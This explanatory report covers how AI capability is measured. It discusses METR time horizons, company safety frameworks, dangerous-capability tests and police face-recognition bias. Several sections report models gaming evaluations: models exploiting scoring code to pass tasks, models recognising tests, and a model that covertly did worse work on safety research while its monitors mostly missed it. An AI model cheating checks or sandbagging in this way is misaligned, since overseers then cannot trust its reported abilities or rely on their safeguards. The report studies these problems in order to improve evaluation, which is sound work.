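The original suite had 170 tasks, of which 14 would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased these numbers to 228 and 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these (in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets):

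| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

In version 1.1, the top of the interval is 2.7 times the bottom for o3 and 4.3 times the bottom for Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top is about 12 times the bottom. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR on these results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

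The intervals widen because METR needs failures as well as successes to find the point where success falls to 50%, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks and the slope is 0.6. Its estimated horizon is 16 hours if it solves five and about 43 hours if it solves seven. A model with a true success rate of 50% will solve seven or more about 17% of the time. Adding short tasks would hardly help, because a strong model solves nearly all of them.

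The long tasks added in version 1.1 lowered the top of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Newer models soon exceeded what that suite could measure reliably, too. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By August, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

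*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the new task suite METR released on 20 November, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

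### Tasks, human times and agent software

Changing the tasks changed the trend as well as the individual estimates. Version 1.1 lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (4.6-fold growth a year) to 131 days (6.9-fold). METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and regards the new suite as an improvement overall.

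The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and fits a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. On this curve, difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch probably explains part of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

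Small choices in the analysis matter more when a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that constrains the fitted curve. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

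The times METR records for humans are a larger source of doubt. Its contractors have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they come to each task without knowing the project. METR says this probably makes its times too long for an expert. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours could then be anything from 2.3 to 12 hours.

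METR also ignores contractors' failed attempts, although a contractor who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. When ErnestScribbler included these attempts, the estimated horizons rose by 28–47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations, since a constant bias cancels out of a trend. A bias that grows with task length would affect the doubling time. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors.

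The agent software seems to matter less. When METR moved to a different testing platform, its estimate on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78 for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all the changes were within the intervals. On the new suite, the three models that METR ran on both platforms scored almost the same on each. A commenter in a forum discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, says that METR also tried the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference from its own software.

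### Runs in which the model cheated

A model can pass the automatic marking without doing the work, for example by finding and exploiting the scoring code. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

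METR's scoring of runs in which a model cheats can change a long horizon considerably. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 50 honest successes, 10 cheats and 40 failures, and the slope is again 0.6.

| Treatment of the 10 cheats | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60% | 26 hours |
| Leave out | 56% | 21 hours |
| Count as failures | 50% | 16 hours |

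The first row counts work the model never did. The last row may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without one. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do should therefore look at the middle row too, while a buyer who needs finished work can use the last.

Reviewers also miss some cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case that its transcript search found in older test data, but it warns that the search may have missed others.

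If every model cheated equally often, cheating would not change their rankings. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). That range is narrow enough for a rough comparison of the models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that cheating can make a test overstate what a model can do, and AISI reviews its published capability results by hand.

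How often models cheat depends on how easy a task makes it, so the gaps between their cheating rates could be wider on METR's tasks. Suppose two models each solve 50 of 100 tasks of 16 hours honestly, and one passes 2 more by cheating while the other passes 30 more. With a slope of 0.6, counting the cheats as successes would give horizons of about 18 and 79 hours, although both models did the same amount of honest work. Unless someone reviews the runs, a ranking by time horizon could favor the model that cheats most.

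### Where the intervals got lost

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (Fox) describes the chart of METR's estimates as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), in which three of the people behind that report summarised an update for policymakers, states that the time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. The summary includes the 50% success rate and the type of task but no uncertainty interval. METR's interval for GPT-5 at the time ran from about one hour to nearly five, and a few months later METR raised its estimate for the model to more than three and a half hours.

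In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra gave the full interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate and told readers not to take the number literally, but still concluded that the forecast had been too cautious. The November estimate of a work week is about at the top of Cotra's range, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

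Other forecasts use only the trend. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post, used the faster growth in version 1.1 to support a median forecast of three years until artificial general intelligence. The author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Doubling times can also change when they are reported secondhand. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, but Kwa and colleagues reported about seven months, with possible acceleration since 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 64-fold with a four-month one.

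Articles for general readers mostly leave out the interval. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) says that in April an AI could do "17 hours of human work", a figure in the range that METR calls unreliable, though it adds that the benchmark then ran out. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study the chart and that AI companies compete over their scores.

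METR gives priority to evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI, for which companies set their own thresholds. A 16-hour limit in a safety framework or a law would be hard to apply to Opus 4.6, because the model's interval extends far below and far above it. Legislators may soon face this problem. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argued that the law should require AI labs to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and it offered success rates by task length as one of its own measures.

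### Criticisms and METR's replies

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is too low a standard, because reliability is the main weakness of generative AI. METR replies that it also publishes 80% horizons, which follow a very similar trend, and that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, where a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. That is a fair answer on 99%, but Marcus also points out that the task suite can still measure 80% horizons. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, and METR has more tasks and better timings at that length. The 80% figure would therefore be the more useful headline for the strongest models.

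Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the criticism of its tasks, saying that they are "cleaner" than real work and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The biased sample could make METR's estimates in hours badly wrong, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest that it distorts the trend less.

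AI may be improving faster on METR's tasks than on work that is hard to check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR could score all its tasks automatically. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different task lengths, but this does not settle whether progress is slower on open-ended work.

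In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that these more creative tests were a welcome change, according to Newsroom America.

In OpenAI's internal data for October, its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Putting these rates into the logistic formula gives a horizon of roughly two hours, compared with about a work week on METR's suite. OpenAI's staff know their own code, so they would finish a given job faster than METR's contractors. That explains some of the difference, but hardly a factor of twenty.

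In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about current abilities and future growth. The argument about current abilities is strong for anyone who reads the hours as a description of office work. The argument about future growth is less certain, because OpenAI's agents also improved quickly, from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks in seven months. Naam also criticizes forecasts that AI will do jobs worth years of human work by 2027, which go well beyond METR's own trend. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about ten work weeks after a year.

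METR has also tried a measure that needs no pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls the human cost very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. For now, the new measure shares this weakness with the long tasks.

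## Dangerous-capability tests in company safety frameworks

Laws set thresholds for training compute, and the companies that build the most capable models set their own thresholds for what a model can do. A company's safety framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will apply to a model that has them. Lawmakers built on these frameworks for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

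### Thresholds and the safeguards attached to them

| Company and framework | Thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; ability to sabotage high-stakes work; automated research | Filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model for weapons risks; mostly monitoring, security projects and published risk reports for the others |
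| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Security measures, and a safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) before release |

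Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its critical ones, so that a test gives warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic once required a similar margin, equal to a sixfold increase in computation, but dropped the number in 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how much margin was enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at each level, but an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that the framework gives no details of the tests. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework. By November it had added safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

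Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most detailed definitions. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably relate to automation. Doubling the speed means making two years of ordinary progress in one, so if effective computing power ordinarily grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

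Crossing a capability threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. The first version of its safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

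### What a low score can rule out

Companies have mostly used dangerous-capability tests to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards. The argument, which Anthropic calls a "rule-out", has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Coverage.** The test includes something a dangerous model would have to be able to do.
2. **Elicitation.** The testers drew out the best performance the model is capable of.
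3. **Effort.** The model did not hold back.
4. **Conclusion.** The model scored below the line, so it does not have the dangerous ability.

To satisfy the coverage premise, a test should be easier than the dangerous task itself. The evidence for coverage therefore comes from experts who know which steps an attacker could not skip. Someone who cannot write a sound laboratory protocol with a model's help is unlikely to carry one out, so failure on paper is informative. Success is much less informative, because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that a protocol does not cover, so a company learns almost nothing from a rule-out test once models start passing it.

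Developers need evidence that a determined outsider could not get much more out of a model than their own tests did. Anthropic gave its models a piece of code to make faster and judged that a 200-fold speedup represented about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard agent software, just below the 8-hour threshold, and 427-fold with an experimental version, well above the 40-hour threshold.

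Ordinary mistakes can also affect test results. Anthropic discovered that its test software had limited models to a fifth of the text they could take in, and it had to retest Opus 4.6. In 2024, it had acknowledged that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). To reduce such errors, it now gives models tools, tests versions without refusal training, and reports the highest score from several versions.

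Even modest doubt about each premise can leave a substantial chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, that each of the three premises independently has an 85% chance of holding, and that the test misses the danger if any of them fails. A dangerous model would then score low 39% of the time. If a harmless model always scores low, a low score reduces the official's probability of danger from 30% to about 14%. If each premise had a 98% chance of holding, the probability would fall to about 2.5%. A company that considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm should add safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds 5%, so it would need them in the first case but not the second.

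### Models that recognise a test or hold back

AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and even what the test is for. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the areas for which it is still developing tests.

OpenAI measured something close to it in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. The company gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities research. It completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap.

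If the 16% represents what the model can do, the 10% is too low by more than a third. With any threshold between the two figures, the verdict would depend on how the testers described the purpose of the work. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. These were not dangerous-capability tests, but a request to help with a simulated weapon seems at least as likely to raise such doubts as safety research is. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and the company did not find the exact cause.

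Testers can check the effort premise as the experiment did, by presenting the same task with different stated purposes and comparing the scores. A gap is strong evidence that the model held back, but the absence of a gap is weaker evidence of full effort, because a model that held back under every description would also show no gap. Developers need to repeat the check for each model, since Astra had a gap and Sol did not.

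Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had AI review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to show that the results were not misleading. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but only to the extent that it reflects what the model is doing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, late in testing, it had found oversights that had put it at risk of overestimating how reliable such monitoring was.

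### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3, a set of safeguards it had never used before. Anthropic had ruled out that any of its earlier models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. It could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model could provide such help.

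Part of the evidence was an uplift trial, an experiment in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, a second could also use Claude Sonnet 4, and a third could also use Claude Opus 4, with both models' safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and graders marked the plans against a list of criteria.

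| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 times |

The groups were small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's effect is about 1.7 to 3.7 times. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that, but the interval is too wide to show whether the effect is above or below a threshold of, say, 2 or 3.

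The coverage premise was less well supported than the statistics. The trial measured the quality of written plans, and a plan that scores 2.5 times as high does not make an attack 2.5 times as likely. The participants also differed from terrorists in motivation and resources. A low score could have helped rule out dangerous capability, but the high score left Anthropic unsure how dangerous the model was.

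Applying the safeguards was still sensible. They were mainly filters for a narrow set of chemical and biological requests, and stronger protection against theft of the model. If they were unnecessary, some biologists would have harmless questions refused, though Anthropic can exempt trusted users. Leaving them off a dangerous model could have caused enormous harm, so even a modest probability of danger was enough to justify them. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, which had a smaller effect, under the older safeguards.

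The precise result mattered less once the filters were in place. In 2026 Anthropic ran a harder trial with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
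| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Anthropic had decided that fewer than 1.8 failures would be notable. The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, but its group had three days instead of four to fit in the 16 hours, so differences of about one failure between trials may mean little. If the danger required a nearly faultless protocol, 4.3 failures would have ruled it out. Anthropic did not draw that conclusion. The model had passed its other tests of virology knowledge, and the company kept the filters.

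### Staff opinion in place of tests

The same system card, the technical report Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes the harder decision of whether the model crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic's earlier tests were research tasks, and failing them would show that a model lacked the necessary skills. Mythos Preview beat the top human performance on all of them, so the company said the tests no longer gave any evidence that the model fell short of the threshold.

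Anthropic instead asked 18 staff members about the model's strengths and limitations. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. For the previous model, the numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected that they would have fallen again, but it held no such discussions this time.

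The survey for that previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows why such discussions can mislead. It had 16 respondents, and the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as under 50%. Anthropic would see the same result whether all 16 respondents thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

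Five survey respondents first gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and not with the others, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Following up only on worrying answers can correct overestimates of the model's abilities, but it leaves all the underestimates in place. Anthropic also told respondents at the start that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and asked them about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

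METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. A larger survey would not correct this bias, because respondents share it.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The evidence from public use was good, but a company cannot have it before release.

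For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked at whether its models were improving faster. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single score and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, on either side of the threshold of 2, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods.

Anthropic judged that AI had not caused the acceleration and that the threshold had therefore not been crossed. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said AI had not contributed significantly to those advances. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

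Its other main argument was about productivity. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, and Anthropic calculated that it would take roughly ten times that uplift to double the pace of progress, since research also needs computing power. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 and 40^0.19 ≈ 2

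so the model would have sped up progress by about 30%. With an exponent of 0.5 in place of 0.19, the same fourfold gain would have doubled the pace and crossed the threshold. The conclusion rests on that exponent far more than on the 18 opinions. It was probably right in April, given how often the model still made basic errors that its users had to catch, but an outsider could not verify it from the published figures.

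The judgement soon changed. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

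METR had meanwhile reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July, but no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Waiting for a clear result would have meant acting after the acceleration had happened. Acting on forecasts avoids that delay, but those behind Anthropic's decision are not public.

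For novel biological weapons, Anthropic has relied on expert opinion. More than a dozen specialists rated Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic would have considered it a plausible sign of danger if a third of them had given a 4. By June, Anthropic considered the judgement much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

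The threshold had also changed by then. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. Anthropic conceded in April that, read literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models. In May it rewrote the threshold to cover models that can substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists. The new wording fits the danger better, and Anthropic explained the change publicly. But when a company can change a threshold as its models approach it, somebody else needs to check that the company based the change on the danger and not on convenience.

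### The argument that companies shape their own measurements

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026), doubt that better tests can solve the problem. They argue that AI measurements are not independent of what they measure, because the same competition and incentives shape both. Companies organise development around test results, and those results feed back into training. A model can adapt to a test without anybody intending it, whereas a person has to understand a test to game it.

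Gasser and colleagues use Volkswagen as a comparison. Its engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. AI developers could deliberately make a model behave differently during tests, but Gasser and colleagues think the deeper risk is a model learning to do this by itself. They accept that stricter tests help for a while but expect every test to become less reliable over time.

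They would therefore have regulators and auditors regularly check whether tests still measure what they are meant to measure. Every evaluation framework would carry a sunset clause and expire unless revalidated. Evaluators would use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single score, and would study how a test failed before replacing it.

The evidence supports the part of this argument about organisations better than the part about models. Anthropic chose the 18 people it surveyed, wrote the questions, set the thresholds and decided what to redact. OpenAI can also reorganise the people who do the measuring. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains.

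The claim that models adapt to every test is harder to support for dangerous-capability tests. Companies benefit from high scores on ordinary benchmarks but from low scores on dangerous-capability tests. If strong pressure were pushing these scores down, they would have stayed below the companies' own thresholds. Instead, scores rose until the tests stopped being useful, as the companies themselves reported. However, the Astra result shows that a gap can grow during training without anyone planning it, so the risk is real, although the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

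#### Outside testing and government institutes

One response is to have outsiders do the testing. METR's reviews found faults in Anthropic's survey that readers of the system card could not have seen. A later METR review found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

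Outside reviewers still depend on the company for access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the survey, although it removed nothing. Its policy now allows outside reviewers to publish criticism if they do not disclose confidential information, and it bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. But the policy requires a public review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions. In other cases, Anthropic must arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, and that review can stay private.

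Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute do not sell models, so they have less reason to want a particular result. They can also have access to classified knowledge about weapons, which lets their tests cover more. They do not solve the effort problem, because a model can recognise a test whoever runs it. Government evaluators in the United States also need the developer's cooperation, whereas the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026.

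#### Acting before the answer is clear

The other response is to stop requiring proof of danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was isolating test environments, monitoring all of Astra's agentic work and pausing internal activities that did not meet the new standard.

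This approach makes the assumption that the model tried its best less important. If Astra had held back in its cybersecurity tests, its true ability would have been higher than OpenAI measured, and the safeguards would have been even more necessary.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company will not accept such delays and computing demands each time a test is ambiguous, and competitors may not accept them at all.

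Companies also need to decide on safeguards in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development for a Critical model but did not specify them. The company defined stronger security requirements only after the Hugging Face breach in July, and on 18 August it still had many Astra workloads paused because they did not yet meet those requirements. Anthropic had already listed safeguards for its research threshold, including comprehensive logs of its AI development and AI systems that search those logs for threats. It has not committed to adopting stricter recommended measures unilaterally, such as being able to show that even its most senior employees could not misuse its models.

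## Face recognition accuracy by ethnic group and sex

British police use face recognition software to identify people in pictures such as CCTV stills. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The software has a threshold that determines which faces an officer sees. In December 2025 the government published test results that break down the software's error rate by ethnic group and sex. The breakdown prompted a national inspection, and the government now plans to make such testing compulsory.

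### What happens in a search

The software converts each face into numbers and scores how similar the unknown face is to every photograph in the database. It returns the photographs that score above the threshold, best match first, and officers look through these candidates. A search can fail in two ways, and each has its own rate:

**False positive identification rate = searches that return anyone ÷ all searches**, for people who are not in the database

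**False negative identification rate = searches that do not return the right person ÷ all searches**, for people who are in the database

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. A false positive can harm someone whose photograph is in the database by making them a suspect. People wrongly matched usually share the ethnic group and sex of the person being searched for, so a search for a Black woman mostly puts other Black women at risk.

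### The laboratory's tests

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the software police use on the national database, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used about ten photographs each of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. It added a reference photograph of each person to roughly 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people whose reference photograph it had left out.

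| Threshold | Right person missed, everyone | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The gap between groups is wide at low thresholds and disappears at 0.90, where there are no false positives at all. But at 0.90 the groups differ in how often the software misses the right person:

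| Group | People tested | False positives at 0.80 | Right person missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 9.5% |

When the results are split only by ethnic group, the false positive rate for Black people at the 0.80 threshold is 5.5%, which is not representative of either Black women or Black men. The rate is 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men when the results are split only by sex, even though white women had almost no false positives.

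### How an average hides a group

Suppose that 90% of searches have a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other 10% have a rate of 5%:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

The software is wrong once in 20 searches for the smaller group, which receives 85% of all the false positives. A police chief who saw only the overall rate of 0.59% would think the software was wrong about once in 170 searches.

The real test's overall rate of 2.7% also depends on the mix of groups in its sample, which has similar numbers of people from each. Weighting the six groups' rates by arrest numbers from the early 2020s, when white men made up 69% of arrests, lowers the overall rate to about 0.55%, even though the software is the same and the rate for Black women is still 9.9%.

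The laboratory did its own weighting by arrest figures, at a threshold of 0.70. Black women accounted for 1% of arrests but 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first. The laboratory also concluded that whom the police search for can affect the make-up of these lists more than bias in the software does. This holds for white men, whose share rose from 4% with equal numbers of searches per group to 29% with the arrest figures. But Black women in the database still appear on the lists far more often than the number of searches for Black women would suggest.

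The Home Office's headline figure was that, at the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. This figure does not measure false positives. *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, published in The Conversation in February 2026, cited it to argue that concern about non-white faces was out of date.

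The Home Office and the police refused to disclose the setting, but the 99% figure gives a clue to it. In the laboratory's table, the software finds the right person at least 99% of the time only at settings of about 0.80 or below. At those settings, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database returns someone else.

### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

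Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to documents obtained for Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal to November 2024. The public did not learn of the bias for another year.

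The forces complained that they had lost leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had greatly reduced the effect of bias, but described the harm to police work as significant. Officers treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and at least two people are supposed to check it. On this view, a false positive takes a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed match may leave an offender free.

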